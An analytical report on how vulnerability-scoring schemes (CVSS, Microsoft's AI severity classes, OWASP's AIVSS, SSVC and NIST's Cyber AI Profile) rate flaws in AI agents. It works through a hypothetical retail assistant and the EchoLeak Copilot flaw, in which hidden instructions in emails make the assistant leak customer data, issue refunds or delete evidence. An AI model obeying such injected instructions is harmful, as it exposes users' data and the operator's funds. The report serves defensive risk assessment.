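| None | 8.7 High |
| The attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 8.2 High |
| A member of staff must open the email (passive interaction) | 7.1 High |
| A separate customer database also loses confidential data | 9.2 Critical |
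| The attacker can also trigger refunds at will (high integrity damage) | 9.3 Critical |
| Nobody has published or attempted an exploit (threat metric) | 6.6 Medium |
| The retailer masks most customer details before the assistant sees them (environmental metric) | 6.9 Medium |
| Both of the last two | 2.7 Low |

### What happens to findings B to E

| Finding | Can an assessor score it? | Result |
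|---|---|---|
| B: refunds without limit or approval | Only together with a way to exploit it | 8.7 if hidden instructions can trigger refunds |
| C: wrong policy answers | No | None |
| D: unsigned model adapter | Only by assuming that someone has tampered with it | 9.2 in the worst case |
| E: no spending cap | Only if the service itself suffers | 8.7 if the assistant stops, 0.0 if only the bill grows |

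An attacker can use the hidden instructions in finding A to exploit the refund tool in finding B. The high damage is then to integrity instead of confidentiality, and the score is still 8.7. The size of the possible refunds does not affect the score because no base metric measures financial loss.

Finding C has no attacker, so an assessor cannot answer the questions about privileges, complexity and distance. The assessor could score a different flaw, in which someone plants a false returns policy in the document store, but fixing that flaw would not stop the assistant from misreading the real policy.

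The score of 9.2 for finding D is based on the assumption that an attacker has replaced the adapter, under conditions the attacker does not fully control, and can use it to control everything the assistant can do. If the adapter is sound, there is nothing to exploit yet, so the score reflects this assumption more than the adapter file itself.

The score for finding E depends on what counts as availability. Wunder and colleagues quote the version 3.1 guide, which limits the metric to the performance and operation of the service. A flood of emails that exhausts the retailer's quota and stops the assistant therefore counts. If the assistant handles the flood with no loss of performance but doing so costs 40,000 dollars, availability is unaffected, and the score is zero unless there is some other impact. The security team would have to record that loss elsewhere, for example in an estimate of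 expected losses.

Missing safeguards were already hard to score before generative AI. Wunder and colleagues included two in their survey, a server that reveals its software version and a cookie without a standard protective setting. Participants rated these None in severity more often than any other test case (9.2 and 7.1 per cent of ratings, against at most 3 per cent for the rest). Some objected that a missing precaution is not a vulnerability, and one had picked the physical attack vector just to get a low score.

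### Attacks that succeed some of the time

A hidden instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next because the model's output varies, whereas conventional exploits often work every time against an unpatched system. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that attacks on probabilistic systems are harder to classify, report and repair, partly for this reason.

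Version 4.0 can partly account for this. An assessor can set attack requirements to Present when an attacker may have to try several times, which lowers finding A from 8.7 to 8.2. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works 90% of the time could receive the same score as one that works 3% of the time.

The success rate of a single attempt also matters less when an attacker can easily make many. An attack with a 3 per cent chance per email has about a 95 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 emails (1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>), provided the attempts are independent. Limiting emails per sender, or raising an alert after the first few failures, would reduce that chance far more than a small improvement in the model. A useful metric would therefore need both the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker can make unnoticed.

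The score also depends on which tools the model is connected to. If the retailer's assistant could only draft replies for staff, with no access to customer records or outgoing mail, the same hidden instruction might spoil a draft. With low integrity damage as the only impact, the score would be 6.9, even though the model's weakness would be the same. A company that sells the model can't know which tools its customers will connect, so any impact score it publishes is based on a hypothetical application. The retailer can correct the score with environmental metrics, but has to do so again whenever it adds a tool. OWASP's AIVSS includes an agent's tools and autonomy in the score itself.

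### How far assessors agree

Wunder and colleagues gave each of 196 participants four common vulnerabilities to score. They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone chooses the same value and about 0 when the answers look random.

| Metric and test case | Split of answers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, malicious web page opened in Chrome | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
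| Attack vector, malicious PDF | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| User interaction, malicious code stored on a website | 58% required | 0.02 |
| Scope, five test cases | About 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Scope, a metric in version 3.1, records whether the harm reaches beyond the component that has the flaw. One participant said that asking ten people about it was like tossing ten coins. The argument about the PDF case also applies to AI assistants, because malicious content arrives over the network but the program that mishandles it is reading a file or an email.

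When 59 participants scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent gave severity ratings that differed from their original ones. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the documentation improved accuracy, but about 30 per cent of respondents had never opened it. The researchers chose metrics they expected to cause trouble, so these figures probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole.

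A single organisation seems able to score flaws consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares CVSS 3.1 scores from the NVD with those from the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers for publicly known flaws. Oracle, which has many comparable records, scored similar flaws consistently. A retailer could aim to do the same by writing rules for, for example, how it treats hidden instructions, and applying them every time.

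Assessors can agree on a metric that is still not useful for ranking. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. Three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) scored the attacks under an older version of CVSS and three other methods, and the researchers averaged the answers and reviewed the reasoning. The attack vector was rated Network for 55 of the 56, and most attacks needed no privileges and no action by a user. The researchers concluded that CVSS does not distinguish such attacks well enough and suggested adding the success rate.

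Their scores support this only in part. Eight evasion attacks, which alter an input so that the model misjudges it, received only two different scores, 5.9 and 7.5, but eight prompt injection attacks ranged from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). A metric that has the same value for every attack may also be accurate, since people mostly reach language models over a network. And the attacks came from research papers and weren't tied to a particular application, though much of the variation in damage would depend on the application.

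Using AI systems as raters adds some doubt about the scores. When the researchers tested them on nine known software flaws, seven of the CVSS vectors matched the published ones exactly, but the published scores were old enough to have been in the models' training data. Llama also misread user interaction as an action by the attacker until a researcher corrected it.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 48 threats to AI agents that make payments through a Google protocol. It used AIVSS to score each threat separately for every deployment design to which the threat applied. Only eight threats reached the High band in any of the five designs, so the scores separated a small group from the rest. AIVSS adjusts its scores for agents, so CVSS alone might not have done the same.

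CVSS scores hardly agree with methods that measure something other than severity. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compares CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and with Microsoft's Exploitability Index. Agreement beyond chance was 0.00 and 0.01, where 1 is perfect. This doesn't necessarily mean that any of the scores are wrong, because attackers may ignore a severe flaw.

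### EchoLeak and its two scores

In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that works with a company's own documents and messages. The researchers who disclosed the flaw named it EchoLeak. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that an attacker could make Copilot leak internal data without any action by the user. The flaw broadly resembles finding A.

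GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains two version 3.1 scores for the flaw, one from Microsoft and one from the NVD.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, complexity, privileges, user interaction | Most severe value for each | Most severe value for each |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 Critical | 7.5 High |

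Two metrics, scope and integrity, account for the whole difference of 1.8 points. Changing only the scope in the NVD's vector raises its score from 7.5 to 8.6, changing only integrity raises it to 8.2, and changing both raises it to 9.3. The record contains no reasons for either choice. An assessor could defend either scope, depending on whether Copilot and the documents it reads count as one component or several. The integrity rating may depend on whether steering Copilot's output counts as tampering with data.

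CVSS 4.0 drops the scope metric, but assessors must still decide where Copilot ends to separate damage to the vulnerable system from damage to subsequent systems. For finding A, that decision raised the score from 8.7 to 9.2, crossing the same line between High and Critical.

Microsoft's full vector also records that no exploit was proven and that an official fix existed, which reduces its score from 9.3 to 8.1 under the version 3.1 formula. Even the lower score had little bearing on customers' priorities. Field Effect reports that Microsoft had applied the fix on its own servers in May, that nobody had seen the flaw exploited, and that customers had nothing to do. A company that required every Critical flaw to be patched within two days would have raised an alarm under Microsoft's 9.3 but not under the NVD's score, though it had no patch to install.

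### Microsoft's fixed classes

Microsoft sorts AI flaws into four classes: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Microsoft (2023) added this scheme to its existing "bug bar", the rules its engineers use to judge reported flaws. An assessor chooses the class whose description fits the flaw, although Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit.

The first category, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. Prompt injection belongs here. It is Critical if the attacker can take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, it is Important. If the attacker can only influence the output, the table gives no severity.

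In the second category, inferential information disclosure, attackers work out protected information by questioning the model. The severity depends on how Microsoft classifies the information.

| What the attacker obtains | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working copy of the model, or its design | Critical | Important | Low |
| Training records, or sensitive details about them | Important | Moderate | Low |
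| Other users' inputs | Important | Low | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data, or overall properties of that data | Moderate | Low | Low |

Finding A would be Critical under Microsoft's scheme because it exposes other people's data and requires no click. If a staff member had to open the email, it would be Important. The same change lowers the CVSS score from 8.7 to 7.1, but both scores are High. User interaction therefore counts for more in Microsoft's classes than in the CVSS bands.

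Two other Copilot flaws show the same split. One needed no user action and exposed confidential data. Microsoft classed it as Critical, yet its CVSS score in STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) is 7.5, from the same base vector that the NVD gave EchoLeak. The other needed user action, and STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists it as Important, with a score of 7.1. Both scores are High, but Microsoft classed the flaws differently. The class can determine whether a researcher gets paid. Only Critical and Important flaws qualified for a Copilot bounty programme that Microsoft ran in February and March 2026, with rewards from 250 to 30,000 dollars.

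The classes leave out much of what worries the retailer. The AI table has no entry for runaway costs (finding E) or for an unsigned adapter. The 2023 scheme had a third category for tampering with a model during training, but Microsoft's current page doesn't list it. Finding B would qualify only if an attacker could use the refund tool through prompt injection. Even then, an assessor would have to decide whether a refund issued with the assistant's own permissions is an action "on behalf of another user".

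For harmful or misleading content, Microsoft's reviewers decide whether a report is in scope but don't give it a severity. The entry on false information requires an intent to deceive, which excludes the unintentional errors in finding C. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) a vulnerability, while OWASP ranks hidden context exposure eighth among its ten risks. A retailer that keeps passwords or discount codes in its system prompt would have more reason to follow OWASP.

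Another vendor's classes can rank the same findings differently. Red Hat rates attacks that cause a denial of service through a model's interface as Moderate, so the version of finding E that stops the assistant would have a class. It also rates the theft of other users' data from a model as Moderate, whereas Microsoft rates the extraction of other users' confidential inputs as Important. Like Microsoft, Red Hat treats harmful content separately from security flaws. A retailer that buys components from both companies can't rank their advisories by class name alone.

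## How AIVSS adjusts scores for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to how freely the affected agent can act. Finding A has a CVSS score of 8.7 (High) and an AIVSS score of 9.4 (Critical). The extra 0.7 points come from features of the retailer's assistant, such as its ability to send email without approval.

AIVSS is still a draft. TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025) dates version 0.5 to 30 July 2025. In November 2025, OWASP expected to release version 1.0 in 2026, according to the blog post *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). Ken Huang (2026), one of the project's five leaders, announced version 0.8 in his newsletter *Agentic AI* on 19 March 2026.

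Descriptions of AIVSS often mix up its versions. The security company Precize says version 0.5 has a "model robustness" metric and a multiplier for complex models, but that version's formula includes neither. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, which appears to be an older draft, focuses on language models and cloud deployments instead of agents. An AIVSS score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number.

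### The case for a separate agent score

Huang, in *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, argues that scoring systems designed for conventional software work poorly for agents. OWASP's version 0.8 document gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent, which could read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor without further help from the attacker.

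OWASP calls this effect a "force multiplier" and gives three reasons for it. Agents can chain several flaws while pursuing a goal. They also turn natural language into actions by other software, so a flaw can cross from one system to another. And their behaviour varies, so a flaw may appear only under some conditions.

CVSS impact ratings can already reflect some of this extra damage, so AIVSS is useful only insofar as its factors add something the CVSS answers left out.

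### The ten factors and the formula

An assessor gives each of ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column scores the retailer's assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person confirms every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 1 |
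| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for searches and answers | Natural language directly drives tools and plans | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Full record of decisions | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
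| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Can take on other roles or cross customer boundaries | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can alter tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 |

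The assistant's total is 5.5, assuming it logs its actions but not its reasons, remembers only the current conversation, uses one account and works alone. The value for tools is debatable because the assistant has only a few tools but can issue refunds without limit.

The total determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 AIVSS adds:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

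AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. OWASP sets the default high, at 0.97, because many attacks on agents are plain text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use other agents to turn a published description into a working attack.

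The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. A safeguard counts as strong only if the organisation has validated it and can enforce it under real operating conditions. The default is 1, so a team has to justify any reduction.

The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and uses the same severity bands as CVSS. AIVSS accepts only CVSS 4.0 scores, so a team could not use either of EchoLeak's CVSS 3.1 scores.

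### Findings A and B

For finding A, the gap is 10 − 8.7 = 1.3. With a total of 5.5 and the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.69. Adding this to 8.7 gives 9.39. With no reduction for safeguards, the score rounds to 9.4.

A factor total of 2 would have been enough to give finding A a Critical rating. Almost any agent built on a language model will reach that total, because natural language drives its tools and its output varies.

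Finding B, the refund tool with no limit or approval step, also has a CVSS score of 8.7 if hidden instructions can trigger refunds. The agent is the same, so finding B's AIVSS score is also 9.4. If the retailer then required staff to approve every refund, an assessor could count this as lower autonomy, a mitigation, or both.

| How the assessor counts the approval step | Finding B |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 9.4 Critical |
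| Autonomy falls from 1 to 0.5, or to 0 | 9.3 Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 7.8 High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.3 Medium |
| Strong mitigation, and autonomy falls to 0 | 6.2 Medium |

The same safeguard lowers the score by 0.1 or by 3.2, depending on how the assessor counts it. At a CVSS score of 8.7, a full point on any factor changes the score by only about 0.13. A retailer that scores its findings with AIVSS needs a written rule for counting approval steps. Otherwise, one assessor could rate a refund tool Critical and another could rate the same tool Medium.

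Under OWASP's definition, an approval step that the payment software enforces could count as a strong mitigation after testing. An instruction telling the assistant to ask staff first would not, because an attacker who can redirect the assistant could also make it ignore that instruction.

### The ten core risks

OWASP names ten core risks of agents and scores one scenario under each. All ten scores use the default threat multiplier and assume no effective safeguards. The last column gives the corresponding score from version 0.5.

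| Core risk | Scenario | CVSS | Factor total | v0.8 | v0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Cascading failures | A message to one agent causes errors in others | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
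| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs the rest | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Identity impersonation | A deepfake agent extorts a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An employee poisons a public relations agent's document store | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Insecure critical systems interaction | False data make an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
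| Supply chain and dependency risk | Malicious code in an open-source library takes over the host | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Untraceability | A programming fault leaves gaps in the logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually steers an assistant into inaccurate answers | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

OWASP calculated each score for one scenario, so the score is a poor guide to the rest of the category. The goal and instruction manipulation category also includes an attack in which an email makes an agent search an inbox, reply with sensitive information and delete the evidence. That attack is very similar to finding A, which scores 9.4, but the category is listed with a score of 7.1 because OWASP calculated it for a much milder attack. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which draws largely on these categories, lists goal hijacking first.

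### What changed after version 0.5

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor total, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. OWASP chose equal weights because it considered the flaw and its surroundings equally important. A severe flaw could therefore score lower than it did under CVSS if the agent had few risky features. The supply chain scenario had a CVSS score of 9.3 and a factor total of 1.0, so its AIVSS score was (9.3 + 1.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.0.

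The severity score of 5.0 did not reflect the attacker's complete control of the host. OWASP defended the score by arguing that the agent was the victim of a conventional software attack, which the agent's special capabilities did little to amplify. In version 0.8, OWASP treats the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor" to which the agent's features can only add, and the scenario now scores 9.7.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
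|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Averages the CVSS score and factor total | Adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 |
| Threat multiplier | Applies to the whole score | Applies only to the uplift |
| Multiplier for an unreported exploit | 0.91, as a suggestion | 0.5 |
| Safeguards | Left to CVSS environmental metrics | Separate mitigation factor |
| Factor replaced | Goal-driven planning | Natural language interface |
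| Output | Score, with its CVSS and factor components | Single score, with the components optional |

With the same factor total of 5.5, version 0.5 would have lowered finding A from 8.7 to 6.9, at the top of the Medium band, while version 0.8 raises it to Critical. Changes in the agent's design also affected the score more under version 0.5, because each factor point added almost 0.5 whatever the CVSS score. OWASP stopped the agent's features from lowering severe scores, but the change left those features with little effect on severe scores.

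Between versions 0.5 and 0.8, OWASP also raised the factor totals for all ten of its scenarios, by 0.5 to 5.5 points, although most of the scenarios stayed nearly the same. The total for the supply chain scenario went from 1.0 to 6.5. For that scenario, OWASP raised non-determinism, opacity, identity and multi-agent interaction from zero to 1 each. The change in the factor list cannot explain the increase, because the new language factor scored zero.

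The change in the factor total made little difference to the supply chain score, which the new formula would have raised to 9.4 even with the old total. For goal manipulation, though, the new formula gives 7.1 (High) with the new total and would have given 5.2 (Medium) with the old one.

### What the formula does to a ranking

All the flaws in one agent may share the same factor total. Rearranging the formula then shows how it changes their order. Let *k* be the factor total divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Without mitigation,

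AIVSS = 10*k* + (1 − *k*) × CVSS

For the retailer's assistant, *k* is 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.53. A one-point difference in CVSS score between two flaws therefore shrinks to 0.47 points, but their order stays the same. For an agent with a factor total of 9, the difference would shrink to 0.13 points.

OWASP says that amplification can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings, and this can happen when the findings come from different agents. For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5 in an agent with a factor total of 9 scores 9.4, while a flaw with a CVSS score of 8 in an agent with a total of 2 scores 8.4. In OWASP's ten examples, however, only one pair changes order, with cascading failures moving above identity impersonation. AIVSS is therefore more useful to a company comparing many agents than to a retailer ranking the flaws in one.

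The formula also concentrates scores in the top bands. Three of OWASP's ten scenarios are Critical under CVSS, three are High, three are Medium and one is Low. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equal, so a team facing all ten problems would have seven tied for first priority.

AIVSS raises the scores of the mildest flaws the most because they are furthest from the maximum of 10. This fits poorly with the idea of a force multiplier, since multiplying a harmless flaw should leave it harmless. Finding E has a CVSS score of zero if the missing spending cap only increases the retailer's bill. AIVSS would give it 10 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 5.3, which is Medium. That score does not depend on the size of the bill, and any other finding with no CVSS impact in the same agent would also get 5.3.

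OWASP says that when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, the main risk comes from how the organisation has set up the agent, so the team should limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before patching the flaw. This advice is reasonable for an agent that an attacker can gradually steer off course, but it doesn't explain why a flaw with no impact should receive a score of its own.

Mitigation can also take a score below its supposed floor, the CVSS score. With strong safeguards, the supply chain scenario falls to 6.5, although its CVSS score is 9.3. No flaw can score above 6.7 with strong mitigation or above 8.3 with partial mitigation, even if attackers are already exploiting it. OWASP chose 0.67 as the lowest mitigation factor because it believes no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust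 it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

### Judgments behind the numbers

Giving every factor equal weight is also a matter of judgment. OWASP separately lists the factors that matter most for each core risk. For untraceability, it lists opacity, identity and non-determinism, but the formula gives these no more weight than persistence or tool access. OWASP said in version 0.5 that it chose the three-point scale to make scoring practical and repeatable. Equal weights avoid the need to justify ten separate weights, but they also let a minor factor offset an important one.

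Some of the factors hardly distinguish the scenarios from one another. OWASP gave opacity the full value in all ten scenarios and autonomy the full value in nine. These factors raise nearly every score by a similar share of the gap, which adds to the crowding.

AIVSS counts tool access twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything an agent can reach through its tools when they rate damage to other systems under CVSS, and then to score tools again as a factor. If the retailer's assistant could only draft replies for staff, finding A's CVSS score would fall from 8.7 to 6.9, its factor total to about 3, and its AIVSS score from 9.4 to 7.8. Although AIVSS was made for agents, it separates the two designs by slightly less than CVSS does, 1.6 points compared with 1.8.

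An agent's variable behaviour can both lower and raise the score. An assessor may lower finding A's CVSS score to 8.2 because the attack sometimes fails, and the non-determinism factor then raises the AIVSS score. Both adjustments are defensible, since variation makes an attack less reliable and the agent harder to control, but the assessor needs to notice that the calculation includes the same property twice.

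Because the factor total adds each feature separately, it also cannot reflect that some combinations are especially dangerous. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes the combination behind finding A, which Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have two of these properties without human approval but requires a person in the loop if it has all three. The retailer's assistant breaks this rule because it has all three and no approval step. Following the rule would block the route behind finding A.

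OWASP's examples show that the method is hard to apply consistently. In the goal manipulation scenario, OWASP rates user interaction as Active because the attacker has to converse with the assistant, but that CVSS metric covers only what people other than the attacker must do. Correcting this would raise the scenario's CVSS score above 2.1. For identity impersonation, the factor values describe the attacker's deepfake agent rather than a system the victim could change. In the water scenario, OWASP gives multi-agent interaction the full value because the agent controls physical infrastructure, which is not interaction with other agents.

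In December 2025 OWASP surveyed contributors to the project about the severity of the ten risks. The respondents had helped to develop the framework, so the survey is hardly the "external validation signal" that OWASP calls it. They ranked access control violation first, followed closely by critical systems interaction and goal manipulation, but the scenario for goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. Cascading failures averaged near the bottom of the survey, but its scenario scores 9.4. The survey therefore gives the formula little support, though the mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because the contributors judged whole categories and the scores cover single scenarios.

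The average survey ratings for the ten risks differed by no more than 31 per cent of the available range. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks are closely connected and need a score with several factors. The averages could also be close because contributors disagreed and their differences cancelled out. The individual ratings would show which explanation is right.

Aviv and colleagues showed that AIVSS could sort 48 threats to payment agents, but this doesn't establish that it can predict which ones will cause harm. A stronger test would have several teams score the same agents separately, then compare the scores with later incidents and losses.

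### SSVC and the choice of an action

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine what action to take. In version 0.8, OWASP says it is drafting an SSVC method for agents with industry and academic partners. The method is separate from the AIVSS formula, but OWASP intends teams to use the two together. Because the method is unfinished, version 0.8 has no agent-specific tree to apply to Finding A.

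The tree that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for ordinary software shows how the method works. An analyst considers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has someone published a demonstration?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?
- How badly would an attack affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being?

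The four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* adds closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner and getting supervisors' attention. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

An attacker can automate finding A by sending many emails. If the attacker gains only partial control, the remaining two questions decide the result.

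| | Medium impact on mission and well-being | High impact on mission and well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration only | Track | Attend |
| Attackers are using it | Attend | Act |

The AIVSS score is 9.4 in all four cases, because raising the threat multiplier from 0.97 to 1 does not change the rounded result and AIVSS does not consider how important the assistant is to the organisation. OWASP would argue that a demonstrated attack on an agent can become a real one almost immediately, so waiting for evidence of exploitation is risky. If OWASP is right, Track is not urgent enough for finding A, and a decision tree for agents should give less weight to whether attacks have begun.

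A numeric score is useful for sorting hundreds of findings from many agents or for setting a release rule, such as no launch with an unresolved Critical flaw. The retailer can learn who should fix finding A, and by when, from an action category but not from a score, provided it has agreed what each category requires. However, action categories don't rank the findings within them, so twenty findings marked Attend would be tied. AIVSS has the same problem under OWASP's rule about bands, which reduces a scale with a hundred steps to four usable levels.

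## How NIST ranks security outcomes

NIST's Cyber AI Profile ranks security outcomes, such as having a named person responsible for what an agent does, while CVSS, AIVSS and SSVC assess known flaws. In the preliminary draft of December 2025, Megas and colleagues proposed a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. Four months later, NIST said it would prefer to drop the priorities.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and the three focus areas

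The outcomes come from the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, voluntary guidance that NIST published in 2024. It has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The functions contain categories, which contain 106 subcategories in total. Each subcategory describes one desired state in a sentence, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. For example, GV.OC-05, the fifth subcategory under Organizational Context in the Govern function, reads "Outcomes, capabilities, and services that the organization depends on are understood and communicated".

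A community profile adapts the CSF to a group of organisations with shared interests. NIST has made them for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. The Cyber AI Profile has a much wider audience. Megas and colleagues chose not to define "AI", and their examples range from search engines and expert systems to LLMs and agents. They divide the subject into three focus areas:

- Secure covers the protection of AI systems, their supply chains and the data they rely on. The retailer's assistant belongs here.
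- Defend covers the use of AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts to find the real attacks.
- Thwart covers attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails or fake a manager's voice. It matters even to a company that has no AI of its own.

Each subcategory has a separate priority in each focus area.

### What the levels mean and who set them

| Level | Name | Meaning |
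|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Most critical for the focus area, so the organisation should usually start here, as resources allow |
| 2 | Moderate | Next in line after level 1 |
| 3 | Foundational | Generally important, but possibly less urgent |

Megas and colleagues stress that "Foundational" does not mean low priority and that every subcategory deserves consideration. The levels do not reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, so a retailer would have to assess difficulty itself.

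Two people from NIST and seven from MITRE wrote the draft, according to its publication record. They drew on a literature review, expert advice, a public workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions that summer. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) repeats NIST's figure of more than 6,500 contributors from its "community of interest".

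Megas and colleagues describe setting the levels as "a subjective exercise" that draws on observations in the field, expertise or both. Their explanation of the levels contains no scoring rule or record of votes, so readers cannot check why an outcome is at level 2 the way they can recalculate a CVSS score from its vector.

### How the levels are distributed

Govern, the first function in the Profile, has 31 subcategories. The last row below is for an organisation that works in all three focus areas and uses each subcategory's most urgent level across them.

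| Govern subcategories | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Defend | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Thwart | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Most urgent of the three | 13 | 12 | 6 |

An organisation that only wants to protect its AI systems has six governance outcomes to start with. One that also uses AI for defence and worries about attackers using it has 13, so the ranking narrows its choice much less. Only ten of the 31 subcategories have the same level in all three areas, and none of those ten is at level 1.

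The levels in Secure are generally higher for the first 14 subcategories of Identify, which cover inventories and most of risk assessment, than for those in Govern. Six are at level 1, the highest, five at level 2 and three at level 3. Adding the Govern subcategories brings the totals to 12 at level 1, 15 at level 2 and 18 at level 3. These 45 are fewer than half of the 106 subcategories, and the split could differ in the functions that cover protection and recovery.

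The reasons given beside the levels suggest that NIST sometimes ranks an outcome by how much AI changes it and sometimes by how important it is. Of the 15 Govern subcategories at level 3 in Secure, 13 have the note "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means that NIST found nothing specific to AI. Level 3 seems to mean that AI changes little for these subcategories, not that they matter less. But GV.SC-07, on managing the risks from suppliers, has the same note and is at level 1. NIST explains that the methods stay largely the same but the outcome is "extremely important".

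NIST does not explain some of the levels, although it says that the considerations include a rationale for levels 1 and 2. For example, GV.RR-03, on providing adequate resources, is at level 2 in Secure with only the standard note.

### Three contrasting rows

| Subcategory | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05: the organisation knows what it relies on and tells the people concerned | 1 | 2 | 3 |
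| ID.RA-06: "Risk responses are chosen, prioritized, planned, tracked, and communicated" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ID.RA-01: "Vulnerabilities in assets are identified, validated, and recorded" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

NIST puts GV.OC-05, which covers knowing what a company depends on, at level 1 in Secure because staff need to know which parts of the business rely on AI, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. In Defend, NIST adds human checks and confidence thresholds for security tools that might act on a wrong output. It found nothing specific to AI in Thwart, which is reasonable, since knowing those dependencies is equally useful against any attacker.

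The order is reversed for ID.RA-06. Securing an AI system requires no new way of choosing responses, so the level is 3, the lowest. In Defend, the organisation should decide in advance when to switch off an AI tool's autonomy during an incident. Thwart also uses ordinary controls, but NIST chose level 1, the highest, because AI increases the threats organisations face and makes attacks easier to carry out.

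NIST ranks ID.RA-01 at level 1 throughout, but for different reasons. AI systems have new kinds of vulnerability, such as susceptibility to malicious input, which also affect AI tools used for defence. Attackers using AI may exploit old vulnerabilities faster, leaving less time to find and fix them.

### The dispute over the levels

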